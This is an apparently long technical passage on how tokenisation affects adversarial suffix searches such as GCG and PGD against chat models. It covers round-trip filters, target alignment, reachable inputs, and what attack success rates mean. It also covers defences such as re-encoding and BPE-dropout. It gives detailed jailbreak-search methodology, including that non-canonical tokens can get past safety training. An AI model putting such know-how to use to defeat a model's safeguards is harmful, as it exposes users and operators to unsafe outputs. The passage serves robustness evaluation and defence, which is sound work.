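The effect of non-canonical tokenisation varies widely between tasks. On one set of school science questions, random splits cut OLMo 2's accuracy from 77.0% to 39.6%. On sums with ten-digit numbers, a non-canonical split that grouped the digits in threes from the right raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

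Models without chat training did far worse. When Zheng and colleagues split a question into single-character tokens, these models often gave garbled replies, such as one that began "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. A model trained only to continue text carries on in the same style, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

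Steger and colleagues found a larger effect in a smaller model, a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Random non-canonical input reduced its accuracy by 29.8%, although training on varied tokenisations made it more robust.

A typical search result probably departs less from its canonical form than the inputs in these experiments, which split tokens throughout the text. A suffix from a search may contain only one or two bad pairs, and Zheng and colleagues found that performance generally fell as the splits became finer. But their averages describe random splits, whereas a search keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, so it will favour an unusual split that makes the target more likely. Steger and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a request's tokens but not its text was enough to get past a chat model's safety training.

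Suppose a search with the toy tokeniser selects [ab, cd] because its loss is 0.4, low enough to guarantee the target under greedy decoding. When a user types "abcd", the model receives [a, bc, d], whose loss the search may never have computed.

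## Discarding or re-encoding: length and alignment

When a candidate fails the round trip, a search program can discard it, replace it with its re-encoded form, or ignore the failure and score the tokens as they are. Suppose the current suffix in the toy tokeniser is [ab, a] and the search proposes c for the second token, giving the candidate [ab, c]. If a user types "abc", the model receives [a, bc] instead. A program that discards the candidate scores neither sequence, one that re-encodes it scores [a, bc], and one that ignores the failure scores [ab, c].

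GCG usually discards candidates that fail the round-trip tokenisation check, while PGD re-encodes them. The choice affects which suffixes the search can find and whether the target stays at the same position in the input.

### Three ways to treat a failed candidate

**Discarding** guarantees that every surviving suffix is canonical and as long as the one it replaces. Its main drawback is that it loses candidates. *AdversariaLLM* puts the rejection rate of one common filter at about 55%, which would leave about 230 of GCG's 512 candidates. A program can replace the lost candidates by drawing more swaps, because decoding and encoding a short suffix takes far less computation than running the model on it.

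The filter also blocks some routes between canonical suffixes. In the toy tokeniser, [a, d] and [c, b] are both canonical, but a search that changes one token at a time can't get from one to the other in two steps, because the possible intermediate suffixes, [c, d] and [a, b], both fail the round trip. The search can go through [a, a] and [c, a] instead, but only if each has the lowest loss at its step.

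**Re-encoding** gives every proposal a score. A filter would discard "abc" only because the search reached it through non-canonical tokens, even though the text may be an excellent suffix. Several proposals can re-encode to the same sequence, as the four non-canonical versions of "abcd" do, so the program should remove duplicates before scoring.

Re-encoding a candidate may also change more than one token. Going from [ab, a] to [a, bc] changes both tokens, while the gradient estimated the effect of changing only one. This does little harm in GCG, which computes the exact loss of each candidate it scores. Changes in length cause more trouble because they shift the target's position in the sequence.

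**Ignoring a failed round-trip check** makes sense when the evaluator can supply token IDs directly, for instance in interpretability research on a local model. The search then has more sequences to choose from, so the lowest available loss is equal or lower. But users of a hosted service can't send token IDs, so a low loss may depend on a tokenisation that none of them could produce.

The evaluator can avoid some of these problems by ignoring round-trip failures during the search and testing the final suffix as text, which takes one round trip and one run of the model. If that suffix fails, though, the whole search has produced something no user can send, so the program should also keep the best canonical suffix found during the search.

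### Comparing tokens or counting them

A round-trip filter can use an identity test, which requires R(t) to equal t, or a length test, which requires only that R(t) and t have the same number of tokens. Equal length is enough to keep the target in place.

The length test accepts [ab, c] and [b, cd], because they re-encode to [a, bc] and [bc, d], which also have two tokens each. It rejects the other four of the toy tokeniser's six failing pairs. In longer sequences, a merge in one place can offset a split in another. For example, [a, b, ab, cd] becomes [ab, a, bc, d], which still has four tokens but a different one in every position.

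Whether this is a mistake depends on which tokens the program scores. If it keeps [ab, c] and computes the loss of [ab, c], the loss is for a sequence that the user's text does not produce. If it keeps only the text "abc" and encodes it again before scoring, the loss is correct. In that case, the program re-encodes candidates whose length stays the same and discards the rest. An evaluator reading someone else's code therefore has to check both the length test and the scoring step.

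With a tokeniser that reproduces every text, comparing texts instead of tokens would let every candidate pass, because t and R(t) always decode to the same string.

### What released programs do

PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*, the GCG module of a toolbox for safety tests, checks whether each candidate suffix keeps the same tokens when decoded and re-encoded. If no candidate passes, the program stops with an error and a suggestion to turn off the filter or start from a different text. According to a code comment, this can happen with the Llama 3 tokeniser and a bad starting text.

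GraySwanAI's *nanoGCG*, a compact implementation of GCG, has the same filter option, also on by default. In their 2025 experiments, Geisler and colleagues used a version of GCG from HarmBench that also applies an identity test, but differs in keeping all the candidates if every one fails.

This case should be rare with a tokeniser that reproduces every text. The starting suffix is canonical because it comes from encoding a text, and at least a few of 512 random swaps will nearly always leave it canonical. If every candidate fails at the first step, a more likely cause is a decoder that alters the text, for example by leaving in a space that the encoder added, so that every sequence fails whatever tokens it contains.

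Stopping with an error at least alerts the evaluator to the problem. Keeping all the candidates lets the run finish, but the filter may have had no effect at any step. A program that uses this rule should record how many candidates passed, or the evaluator can't tell a filtered run from an unfiltered one.

GraySwanAI's program returns the best string together with its loss. If the evaluator switches the filter off, as the error message suggests, that loss may have been computed on tokens that the string doesn't produce when tokenised, so the evaluator should recompute it from the text before reporting it.

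Users of the original GCG code reported related problems. Ecosyste.ms' *llm-attacks/llm-attacks issues and pull requests* lists a report that "cand[-1]" in the filter function may cause an error. This expression takes the last item of a list, so it would fail if the list were empty because no candidate had passed. Another user quotes an error about two arrays that should have been the same length but had 20 and 21 entries, which would be consistent with a suffix gaining or losing a token.

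Before the round trip, some programs exclude tokens that are likely to fail it. PandaGuard excludes every token that doesn't decode to printable ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation), which also removes the incomplete characters described earlier. It excludes the special tokens for start, end, padding and unknown text by ID, so any other special token whose name is printable ASCII could still get through.

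For PGD, the published descriptions differ. The pseudocode that Geisler and colleagues printed in 2024 picks the token with the largest weight at each position and scores the result directly. The version in their 2025 paper decodes and re-encodes these tokens first:

d(X) = encode(decode(argmax X))

Here X stands for the mixtures at all positions, and argmax picks the largest weight in each. Because one round trip is enough to make a sequence canonical, d(X) never fails the test, and PGD needs no rule for when everything fails. Someone who implements PGD from the 2024 pseudocode alone would omit the round trip and unintentionally ignore failures.

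### When the target moves

Re-encoding a suffix can shift every token after it. *ReTokSync* (2026), a paper on hiding messages in text written by a language model, gives an example in which the tokens "any" and "thing" merge into the single token "anything". Suppose this happens in a 20-token suffix. The template is the block of markers between the user's message and the reply, and the target is the three-token greeting from the first example.

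| Part of the input | Positions with 20 suffix tokens | Positions with 19 suffix tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0–9 | 0–9 |
| Suffix | 10–29 | 10–28 |
| Template | 30–34 | 29–33 |
| Target | 35–37 | 34–36 |

The model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the program has to read the target's probabilities one position early. It needs the outputs at positions 34, 35 and 36 with the original suffix, and at 33, 34 and 35 with the shorter one.

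Suppose the greeting's tokens are "Good", "morning" and "!", and the shorter suffix gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.6 and 0.9. The correct loss is 2.92. A program that still reads the outputs at positions 34 to 36 gets the probability of "Good" after "Good", of "morning" after "Good morning", and of "!" after "Good morning!". If these are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, the loss is 18.4, and the search drops a suffix that was worth keeping.

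The error can also go the other way. Some programs look up the expected tokens in the input itself, at the positions where the target used to be. Positions 35 and 36 now hold "morning" and "!", and position 37 no longer exists, so the program multiplies only 0.6 and 0.9, which gives 0.54 and a loss of 0.62. A loss below 0.69 over all three tokens would guarantee the greeting, but this one leaves out "Good", the least likely of the three, so the model may well begin its reply with something else.

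Counting from the end of the input avoids both errors. PandaGuard subtracts the target's length from the total length, which gives 38 − 3 = 35 for the original suffix and 37 − 3 = 34 for the shorter one. This works for any suffix length as long as nothing follows the target. PandaGuard also averages the loss over the target's tokens instead of summing it, so for a three-token target the threshold of 0.69 becomes 0.23.

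Position errors can also occur without re-encoding. According to Ecosyste.ms, users of the original GCG code reported a problem with the input positions for Llama 2, and one of them submitted a correction. Printing the tokens at the positions from which the program reads the target catches most such errors, if it is done before the search starts and again after a change in length.

Researchers who study a model's internal vectors face the same difficulty when they store only the text of a run. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that writes the answer to a sum one digit at a time. The full sequence has 13 tokens, but re-encoding the stored text groups the digits in threes and produces seven, so the answer occupies one position instead of three. An analysis of the seven positions would miss the steps where the model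 worked out each digit. Storing the token IDs avoids this problem, and *AdversariaLLM* stores them for the complete input at every step of a search.

### Token edits and character edits

GCG keeps the target in place because it edits tokens. A swap replaces one token ID in a list of 20 with another, so the list still has 20 entries even if the text gets longer or shorter. The identity test then ensures that re-encoding the suffix gives the same 20 entries.

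Replacing one letter with another keeps the number of characters the same but can change the number of tokens, because the tokeniser may divide the new text differently. In the toy tokeniser, "abab" is [ab, ab], but changing the last letter to c gives "abac", which is [ab, a, c]. This did not affect HotFlip because its classifier took characters as input. A search that edits the characters of a language model's input has to encode each candidate from scratch and find the target's position again.

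Character edits have the advantage of needing no filter. The program encodes every candidate from its text, so each one is canonical from the start.

### Batches and stored computation

Programs score candidates in batches, as a rectangular array with one row per candidate and one column per position. If all suffixes have 20 tokens, the rows already have equal length. PandaGuard stacks the candidates that pass its filter into such an array, so a high rejection rate makes the batch smaller and the step faster. A suffix that re-encodes to 19 tokens leaves its row one token short.

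The usual remedy is to pad short rows with dummy tokens and mask those tokens out of the attention layers. If the dummy token is at the end of the row, counting from the end again gives the wrong position, because the shorter input now has 38 positions and 38 − 3 is 35 instead of 34. Padding at the start keeps the targets lined up, but the program then has to correct the position numbers so that the model treats the request as the start of the input. Grouping the candidates by length avoids padding but produces more and smaller batches.

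Padding may also change the results more than it should. *AdversariaLLM* compared replies generated in batches of unequal length with replies generated one at a time, always picking the most likely token. With Hugging Face's standard function on Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the 256-token replies matched. The toolbox's own function raised this to 71%. The deviations were larger than rounding errors would explain.

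The new function did worse on Microsoft's Phi-3, where its replies stayed identical for 45.6 tokens on average, compared with 54.5 for the standard function. These tests measured generated replies, where one different token changes everything after it, so errors in a candidate's loss may be much smaller. But GCG picks one candidate from hundreds, many with similar losses, so even small errors can change which one it picks. An evaluator can check whether this happened by rescoring the best few candidates one at a time.

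GraySwanAI's program has a probe sampling option that uses a small draft model, such as GPT-2, to narrow down the candidates before the main model scores them. This made searches up to 2.9 times as fast in the developers' tests, but it reintroduces unequal lengths, which the method otherwise avoids, because the draft model has its own tokeniser. Suffixes that all have 20 tokens for the main model may have 18 or 23 for GPT-2.

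Reusing stored computation also depends on alignment. In most language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors for the request are the same for every candidate. A program can compute them once and reuse them throughout the search. The stored vectors are called a prefix cache, which PandaGuard and nanoGCG use by default. In the worked example, the cache covers 10 of the 38 positions, and with a long system message it would cover far more.

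The cache remains valid when the suffix gets shorter, because positions 0 to 9 don't change. It becomes invalid if a merge joins the last token of the request to the first token of the suffix, because position 9 then holds a different token and its stored vectors no longer match the input. The program can't store anything for the template or the target, since both come after the suffix and attend to it.

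Even with a prefix cache, scoring the candidates takes most of the time. Geisler and colleagues measured about 1.3 seconds per GCG step on Llama 3, with 1.2 seconds spent on scoring and 0.1 on the gradient. Splitting the candidates into groups by length, or repeatedly rebuilding the cache, slows down the part of the search that already takes the longest.

PGD is less sensitive to unequal lengths. It puts different requests in one batch, 17 at a time in the 2025 experiments, and proposes only one new suffix for each request at each step. Those requests differ in length, so the program already has to keep track of where each target starts.

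### Re-encoding a relaxation

Re-encoding causes a different problem for PGD, because no gradient passes through it. Picking the largest weight, looking up text and applying merges are all discrete operations. Like the rounded tokens, d(X) stays the same until a different token has the largest weight at some position, and then the whole sequence may change. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

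PGD therefore computes its gradient at the mixtures and uses the re-encoded tokens only to measure progress. The gradient contains no information about merges. Suppose the toy tokeniser is in use and the mixtures at two positions are:

- 60% a and 40% d
- 70% b and 30% c

The largest weights give [a, b], which re-encodes to [ab]. The program therefore scores a one-token sequence, while the gradient describes the effect of small changes to a two-token sequence.

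The merged token ab has an entry in both rows of the mixtures, as every token in the vocabulary does, but no entry represents replacing both positions with a single ab. Raising the weight of ab at the first position moves the input towards [ab, b], which decodes to "abb". Raising it at the second moves the input towards [a, ab], which decodes to "aab". The flexible length in the 2024 version could in principle produce a single ab by putting ab at one position and fading out the other, but that takes two coordinated changes, and the gradient doesn't link them.

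The mixtures can therefore keep changing while the scored tokens stay the same. As long as a and b keep the largest weights, the program scores [ab] at every step and gets the same loss. Suppose the mixtures have a loss of 0.1, the tokens [a, b] have a loss of 0.3, and [ab] has a loss of 2.0. The rounding gap is 1.9, of which 0.2 comes from picking single tokens and 1.7 from re-encoding them.

Recording the two parts of the gap separately is useful because they need different remedies. The entropy projection, whose strength Geisler and colleagues tie to the whole gap, can remove only the first part, since a sequence with all its weight on a and then on b still re-encodes to [ab]. If a large gap strengthens the projection, the program may push the mixtures further towards the pair of tokens that causes this mismatch.

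The 2025 objective, which favours highly graded replies, adds another mismatch. The replies come from the re-encoded tokens, but the program computes the gradient of their probability at the mixtures. If the two inputs have diverged, a reply that is typical for one may be very unlikely for the other.

If 100 steps pass without an improvement, the program restarts from the best suffix it has found or, half the time, from a promising suffix borrowed from another request in the batch. It sets the mixtures to the one-hot vectors of the re-encoded tokens. These tokens are canonical, so picking the token with the largest weight at each position and re-encoding the result gives back the same sequence. Both parts of the gap are then zero, though the next gradient steps can open them again.

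Changes in length complicate the restart. If the best suffix has 19 tokens and the program stores 20 mixtures, one row is left over. Geisler and colleagues kept the prompt length fixed in 2025 to avoid changing each model's code. A program with a fixed number of rows has to fill the spare row with a token, which may merge with its neighbour or cause a new split. The program therefore has to run the round-trip check on the filled suffix and compute its loss before continuing the search from it.

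## Checking the suffix alone or the whole conversation

A suffix can pass the round trip by itself and still turn into different tokens when it follows a request. The toy tokeniser merges b + c first, then a + b, then c + d. Suppose the request ends in the token a and the suffix starts with the token b. Each token survives a round trip alone, but when a user types them together, the tokeniser reads "ab" and returns the single token ab. A search that keeps a and b separate is therefore scoring a token sequence that typed text can't produce.

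The usual filter in GCG programs decodes and re-encodes only the suffix, so it can't detect this. *AdversariaLLM* lists the original GCG code, HarmBench and PandaGuard among the programs with this gap.

### What a bad join changes

For plain BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is, as Vieira and colleagues proved. Two canonical pieces placed side by side can therefore fail only at the pair where they meet. Three of the toy tokeniser's six failing pairs show what can happen there:

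| Request ends in | Suffix starts with | Tokens after joint encoding |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | ab |
| b | cd | bc, d |
| ab | cd | a, bc, d |

In the third row the tokeniser even breaks up the last token of the request, which the evaluator meant to keep fixed.

Checking one pair of tokens is enough to detect a bad join, but the join can change tokens much further away. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, gives an example with a single merge, a + a → aa. The text "aaaa" becomes [aa, aa]. Adding one more a in front gives [aa, aa, a], which moves every token boundary in the original text by one letter. The same happens however long the run of a's is.

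Nidhögg proves that the merge lists of GPT-2 and Llama 3 also set no limit on how far such a shift can travel. The proof leaves out pre-splitting, which confines merges to one chunk and so will usually stop the shift at the next word. Text added at the end has a bounded effect, changing the tokens of at most the last 129 bytes with GPT-2's merge list. To find the tokens the model receives, a program should therefore encode the full text again instead of repairing a few tokens around the join.

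A bad join also tends to persist. Suppose a GCG program with a suffix-only filter picks a candidate whose first token merges with the request. Only swapping that token can fix this, so about 19 out of 20 candidates at the next step still have the bad join.

### The joins in a chat input

Spaces cause trouble at the boundary between request and suffix because many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives the example of OLMo 2, which encodes "Hello wor" as "Hello" and " wor", with the space inside the second token. Suppose a program stores the request as "Hello" and a separate space token, and the search proposes "wor" without a space as the first suffix token. The tokeniser encodes the combined text as two tokens, but the program has three. A fixed space between request and suffix can therefore merge with the first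 suffix token.

GraySwanAI's program lets evaluators place the editable block anywhere in the message. A block in the middle borders the user's text on both sides.

If the template after the message begins with a special token, the end of the suffix cannot merge with it, because tokenisers normally split the text at special tokens before they merge anything. If the template begins with ordinary characters, such as a bracket or a line break, the last suffix token can merge with them.

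Checking the request and suffix together without the template can give a misleading result. Suppose the request ends in a, the suffix is b and the template text after it starts with c. Encoding only the message produces ab at the end, so the suffix appears to merge with the request. But the full text contains "abc", and the tokeniser applies the merge b + c before a + b, so it returns [a, bc] and the suffix merges with the template instead.

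Some templates also strip spaces and line breaks from the ends of a message. A suffix that ends in a line break can then pass the round-trip check on its own but lose its last token when it is inserted into the conversation.

**Template to target.** This join works differently because the model generates the target. The input has already been tokenised by then, so its last token can't merge with the start of the target. Suppose the template ends in "a" and the target is "b". Encoding both as one text gives the single token "ab", but the model has already received "a" and can only add "b". The loss should therefore be computed for "b" given "a".

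That loss may be high for reasons unrelated to the suffix. The tokeniser would have merged the two letters in training text, so b hardly ever followed a as a separate token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) describes this as the partial token problem, in which the probability of a continuation changes because the end of the prompt forces a token boundary that encoding the prompt and continuation together would not have placed there.

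Even without a merge, the target may start with the wrong token. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that Llama 2 begins each reply with a whitespace token. The tokeniser does not add this token to the target, even with the correct template, so the evaluator has to insert it by hand.

Suppose the model gives the whitespace token a probability of 0.99. If the target starts directly with "Good", that word can have a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss on the greeting is at least 4.6. The search then has to find a suffix that stops the model from writing a space. If the target starts with the whitespace token, that token adds only 0.01 to the loss.

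Decoding often removes such characters, so the printed reply doesn't show the mistake. GraySwanAI's program can add a space before the target, but this option is off by default, and whether it helps depends on the model. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the target with a real reply, token by token.

### Canonical sequences and reachable inputs

Whether a sequence is canonical depends only on the sequence and the tokeniser, while reachability also depends on what the user controls. Write m for the user's message and T(m) for the complete text that the service builds around it, including the system message and the markers. A full model input x is reachable if some message m gives

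x = encode(T(m))

A program can check whether any message produces x by decoding x, encoding the resulting text once and comparing the tokens with x. It doesn't need to try other messages if decoding always returns the original text and the template leaves the message unchanged, because only the message in the decoded text could then produce x.

An input can be canonical without being reachable. Suppose the toy template puts a "d" after every message. The sequence [a, bc] is canonical, but no user can make it the full input, because every input ends in "d". Control tokens are a more practical example, because one that passes the round-trip check on the evaluator's machine may still fail on a hosted service. Beyer and colleagues' definition of admissible inputs excludes control tokens and sequences that merges make impossible. They found that GraySwanAI's program failed to exclude control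 tokens that developers had later added to a tokeniser.

Pre-splitting can also produce the reverse case, where a suffix fails alone but belongs to a reachable input. GPT-2's tokeniser merges two line breaks at the end of a text but keeps them separate when a word follows. An editable block that ends in two separate line-break tokens therefore fails the suffix-only check, even though the tokeniser produces those same tokens when a word follows the block in the full message. This can't happen with plain BPE, because every contiguous part of a canonical sequence is also canonical.

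### Encoding everything at once

*AdversariaLLM* replaces the suffix-only check with one on the full conversation. For each candidate, a program can carry it out as follows:

1. Decode the suffix and put its text into the user's message.
2. Apply the chat template to get the complete text of the conversation.
3. Encode that text in one go.
4. Compare every token with the sequence that the search was going to score.
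5. Discard the candidate if any token differs.

The search still has to identify which tokens belong to the request, the suffix, the template and the target. *AdversariaLLM* therefore also provides functions that encode a conversation and split the resulting tokens into these segments, taking merges into account.

One way to do this is to record which characters each token covers. For example, the request "da" and the suffix "bd" join to form "dabd", which the toy tokeniser encodes as [d, ab, d]. The request ends after the second character, in the middle of ab. If the program assigns ab to the suffix, a later swap could delete the last letter of the request. If it assigns ab to the request, the search can no longer change the b. The program can avoid this choice by discarding the candidate. If it re-encodes candidates instead, it has to choose, and should then check that the request's text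 is intact after each swap.

Beyer and colleagues suggest a stricter design, in which the program stores its current state as a string that a user could submit. If the program also scores the tokens it gets from encoding the conversation, those tokens are always ones that a user's message can produce.

### How many candidates fail

*AdversariaLLM* compared the two checks on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The suffix-only check in GraySwanAI's nanoGCG rejected 54.7% of them, and the full-conversation check rejected 56.4%, a difference of about 13,000 candidates. If every candidate that fails alone also fails in the full conversation, just under 4% of those that passed the suffix-only check were unreachable.

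At a rejection rate of 56.4%, about 223 of the 512 candidates in a GCG step remain, about nine fewer than under the suffix-only check. Most of the loss therefore comes from failures inside the suffix. Scoring 512 reachable candidates at this rate would require drawing about 1,174 swaps.

These rates are surprisingly high, given that nearly all pairs of GPT-2 tokens are canonical. If each swap creates two new pairs that fail independently with the same probability, a rejection rate of 54.7% implies that about a third of the pairs fail. But a search does not sample pairs at random from the vocabulary. The gradient may favour word fragments, which merge easily with their neighbours, and a decoder that changes spaces can cause further failures. An evaluator should therefore measure the rejection rate in the actual search instead of estimating it from the vocabulary.

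The stricter check affected 94% of the runs, which is consistent with its catching an extra 1.7% of candidates. The study covers 250 candidates per run, so an average run contained about four that only the stricter check caught. If these failures were spread evenly and independently over all candidates, about 99% of runs would contain at least one.

The 250 candidates are also a small fraction of those GCG normally scores. With nanoGCG's default settings, a run scores 512 candidates at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 in total. The study's figure would match one candidate per step.

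In some cases the stricter check made a much larger difference, but *AdversariaLLM* describes it in two ways. According to the main text, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed existing filters were unreachable. According to the appendix, the stricter check removed up to 15% more candidates than existing filters did. For 1,000 candidates at the average rejection rate, the first description means up to 68 additional rejections. The second means up to 82 if the 15% is relative to the earlier rejections, or up to 150 if it is in percentage points.

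These figures count candidates, but GCG keeps only one candidate per step, so none of them measures how often a search ends with an unreachable suffix. If their unusual token boundaries lower the loss, unreachable candidates will be chosen more often than their share suggests. Even if they don't, a search that checks only the suffix would still choose one occasionally.

### The reported gain of 28%

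*AdversariaLLM* also reports that its corrections raise GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. It plots the result for Llama 2 7B Chat on HarmBench's non-copyright requests. The program tested the current suffix at every step, and a request counted as solved once any suffix had worked.

This gain combines the effect of the stricter check with that of other corrections, including those to the whitespace at the start of the target and the tokens that end a turn. It is also not obvious why a filter that only removes candidates would help that much. The filter can help if the suffix-only search wastes steps on inputs that later fail when supplied as text. But if the evaluator supplies token IDs directly, the extra candidates may count as successes, and removing them can lower the measured success rate.

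Beyer and colleagues, from the same group at the Technical University of Munich, tested some of the corrections separately. On Llama 2 and the first 100 HarmBench requests, GCG succeeded on 91% within 250 steps when the target began with the whitespace token and on 63% when it didn't. The loss also fell much faster with the token, and was soon less than half what it was without it. *AdversariaLLM* used the same model and counted successes the same way, but on a different set of requests, so its results are not directly comparable with this 28-point gap. Still, whitespace probably accounts for most of the gain in *AdversariaLLM*.

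The filter comparison used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and again 100 requests. GCG succeeded on 78% with nanoGCG's filter and on 77% with the stricter filter, which also excludes the control tokens that nanoGCG's misses. The standard error of this difference is about 6 percentage points if the two sets of results are independent, so the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. With the stricter filter, replacing Meta's recommended chat template with Hugging Face's default raised the success rate from 77% to 85%, although with 100 requests even that difference could be due to chance.

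## What a success rate then means

A token search's success rate overstates what a user with text access can do if some successes rely on token sequences that no typed message produces. If the program reads the target's probabilities at the wrong positions or loses good candidates, the search misses suffixes that work, so the rate is too low and the model looks more robust than it is.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 requests with "Good morning!" as the target, and the search succeeds on 60. For 12 of these, encoding the message from text changes its tokens, and only 5 of the 12 still make the model write the greeting. A user could reproduce 53 of the successes. Suppose the program also misread the target's position whenever a suffix changed length, and a corrected version finds working messages for 8 more requests. The rate should then have been at least 61%. The reported 60% was close only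 because the two errors nearly cancelled, so a plausible rate doesn't show that the program works.

The errors depend on the tokeniser and the chat template, so they can also distort comparisons between models. Beyer and colleagues tested GCG on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with the same 100 requests. The attack's success rate was 77% on Llama 3.1, while on Llama 2 it was 91% with the opening whitespace token and 63% without it. An evaluator who forgot the token would have judged Llama 2 more robust than Llama 3.1 by 14 percentage points, when it was actually less robust by 14 points. Both gaps are more than twice their standard errors.

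### From a failed search to a robust model

To get from "the search failed" to "no message makes the model do this", an evaluator needs four premises:

1. The program scored every candidate by the true probability of the target. Misread positions and missing whitespace tokens break this premise, because the program may then drop a suffix that works.
2. The search could have proposed any message that matters. Lost candidates break this one. A fixed length of 20 tokens or a limit to unaccented letters excludes further messages from the start.
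3. If a working message was among those the search could propose, the search would have found it. This fails when the method is weak or the run is short. It also fails when the search spends its steps on unreachable sequences and ends with one that doesn't work as text, since there may be other suffixes that do.
4. No other output would count as the same behaviour. A model that never writes "Good morning!" may still write "Good day!", and a search for the exact words would miss it.

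Including unreachable sequences does not in itself weaken the argument, because if no token sequence works, no text works either. But a search tries only a tiny share of the sequences, so it can't show that none of them works.

One working input is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on attacks against text models, calls successful attacks "unambiguous evidence of vulnerability" and recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure. A successful token search is evidence that the model is vulnerable to users who type their input only if some message tokenises to the sequence the search found.

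How much a failure proves depends on how often the search finds a solution that exists. Carlini and colleagues measured this with their planted test cases, where the ARCA method found 11.1% of the solutions. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a working message exists. If a search would find an existing one with probability p, the chance that one exists after the search has failed is

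(1 − p) / (2 − p)

With p = 0.111, this is 47%, so the failed search has hardly changed the probability. With p = 0.9, it is 9%. Planted solutions may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so p is only an estimate, but without one the evaluator can't tell how strong the evidence from a failed search is.

A search that is too short can also make a defence look better than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a model that ranks documents with a version trained to resist simple text manipulations. The training seemed to reduce the success rate much more when the search could try at most 8,192 variants than when it could try 131,072. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 defences, most of them published with attack success rates near zero. Searches adapted to each defence succeeded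 more than 90% of the time.

### Who can send token numbers

Unreachable sequences may not be a problem for someone who runs an open-weight model, because they can feed it whatever tokens they like. This takes no special skill. The *LLM Inputs* documentation page for vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, describes a prompt format that is a list of token IDs. Some hosted models accept token IDs too. According to OpenAI's documentation, its completions endpoint, which serves older models such as davinci-002, accepts a prompt as text or an array of tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) notes that a service can block non-canonical input by accepting only text, but that this does not protect open-weight models.

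So the right check depends on the access that the evaluator wants to make a claim about:

| What the user controls | Inputs that count | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| One chat message | Reachable inputs | Encode the full conversation from text |
| The complete text, including any template | Canonical sequences | Round trip on the complete text |
| Token IDs | All token sequences | None |
| Embeddings | All vectors | None |

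An evaluator can correctly report token-level successes on an open-weight model if the report states that they are token-level. It is a mistake to present the same rate as the risk from users of a chat service that runs the model.

The objection also proves less about safety than it seems to. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that someone with the weights can remove a model's safety training by training it further, and then needs no suffix. A low success rate therefore does little to stop that person.

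### Text carries over, token numbers do not

Evaluators can transfer only the text of a result from an open model to a hosted one, because token numbers differ between vocabularies. Token 411 may be part of a word in one vocabulary and a bracket in another.

Matching tokens by their text instead of their numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because many tokens have no counterpart. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), 60% of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens are also in Qwen's vocabulary, but only 11% of Qwen's 151,643 tokens are in Llama 2's. Both percentages should give the same number of shared tokens, but they give about 19,200 and 16,700, so they are probably approximate.

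Two tokenisers with identical vocabularies can encode a text differently. Suppose a second toy tokeniser has the same seven tokens but learned a + b before b + c. It encodes "abcd" as [ab, cd], while the original produces [a, bc, d]. A search on the original tokeniser's model might choose [ab, cd], which no user of that model can produce. The second model would receive exactly those tokens from the text "abcd", but they may affect it quite differently because it learned its own embeddings.

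If the text fails on the second model, it may have worked on the first and not transferred, or it may never have worked once its tokens were decoded to text and encoded again. The evaluator can find out which by re-encoding the text and testing it on the first model before trying it on any other. A failed transfer is also only weak evidence that the second model is robust, because the search never used that model's loss.

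Ehghaghi and colleagues report that suffixes from another model succeeded on 15% of requests with Qwen3-8B. They give that model as Tulu 3 in the description of the experiment but as the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the results caption. Tulu 3 is built on Llama 3.1 and uses its tokeniser, whereas Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have nearly the same tokeniser as each other. Without knowing which model was used, readers can't tell from the 15% how well suffixes carry over between tokenisers.

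### Changing the tokens as a defence

A service that accepts only text converts every message into canonical tokens, with no loss of ordinary performance. Operators who accept token IDs can get the same protection by decoding and re-encoding them. Geh and colleagues caution that this loses information when two tokens decode to the same text, as two of Gemma 2's tokens do for the letter q. The protection still holds, because the text is preserved and the result is canonical whichever token the user sent.

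Jain and colleagues tested the opposite approach in 2023, making the tokens non-canonical on purpose. They suspected that a suffix found by search depends on a particular combination of tokens, and that splitting those tokens would disrupt it. Their method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some merges during encoding. For example, if the toy tokeniser skips b + c, "abcd" becomes [ab, cd].

The suffixes were optimised with GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested on both models and on Falcon. The table shows success rates in per cent, with normal encoding and with 40% of the merges skipped.

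| Model | Suffix, normal encoding | Suffix, merges skipped | No suffix, normal encoding | No suffix, merges skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

The defence helped on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half the requests still succeeded. The Falcon results are not very informative, because with normal encoding the requests succeeded more often without a suffix than with one. Skipping merges also made Vicuna slightly worse at refusing plain requests. Jain and colleagues conclude that these models refuse less reliably when the tokens are unusual.

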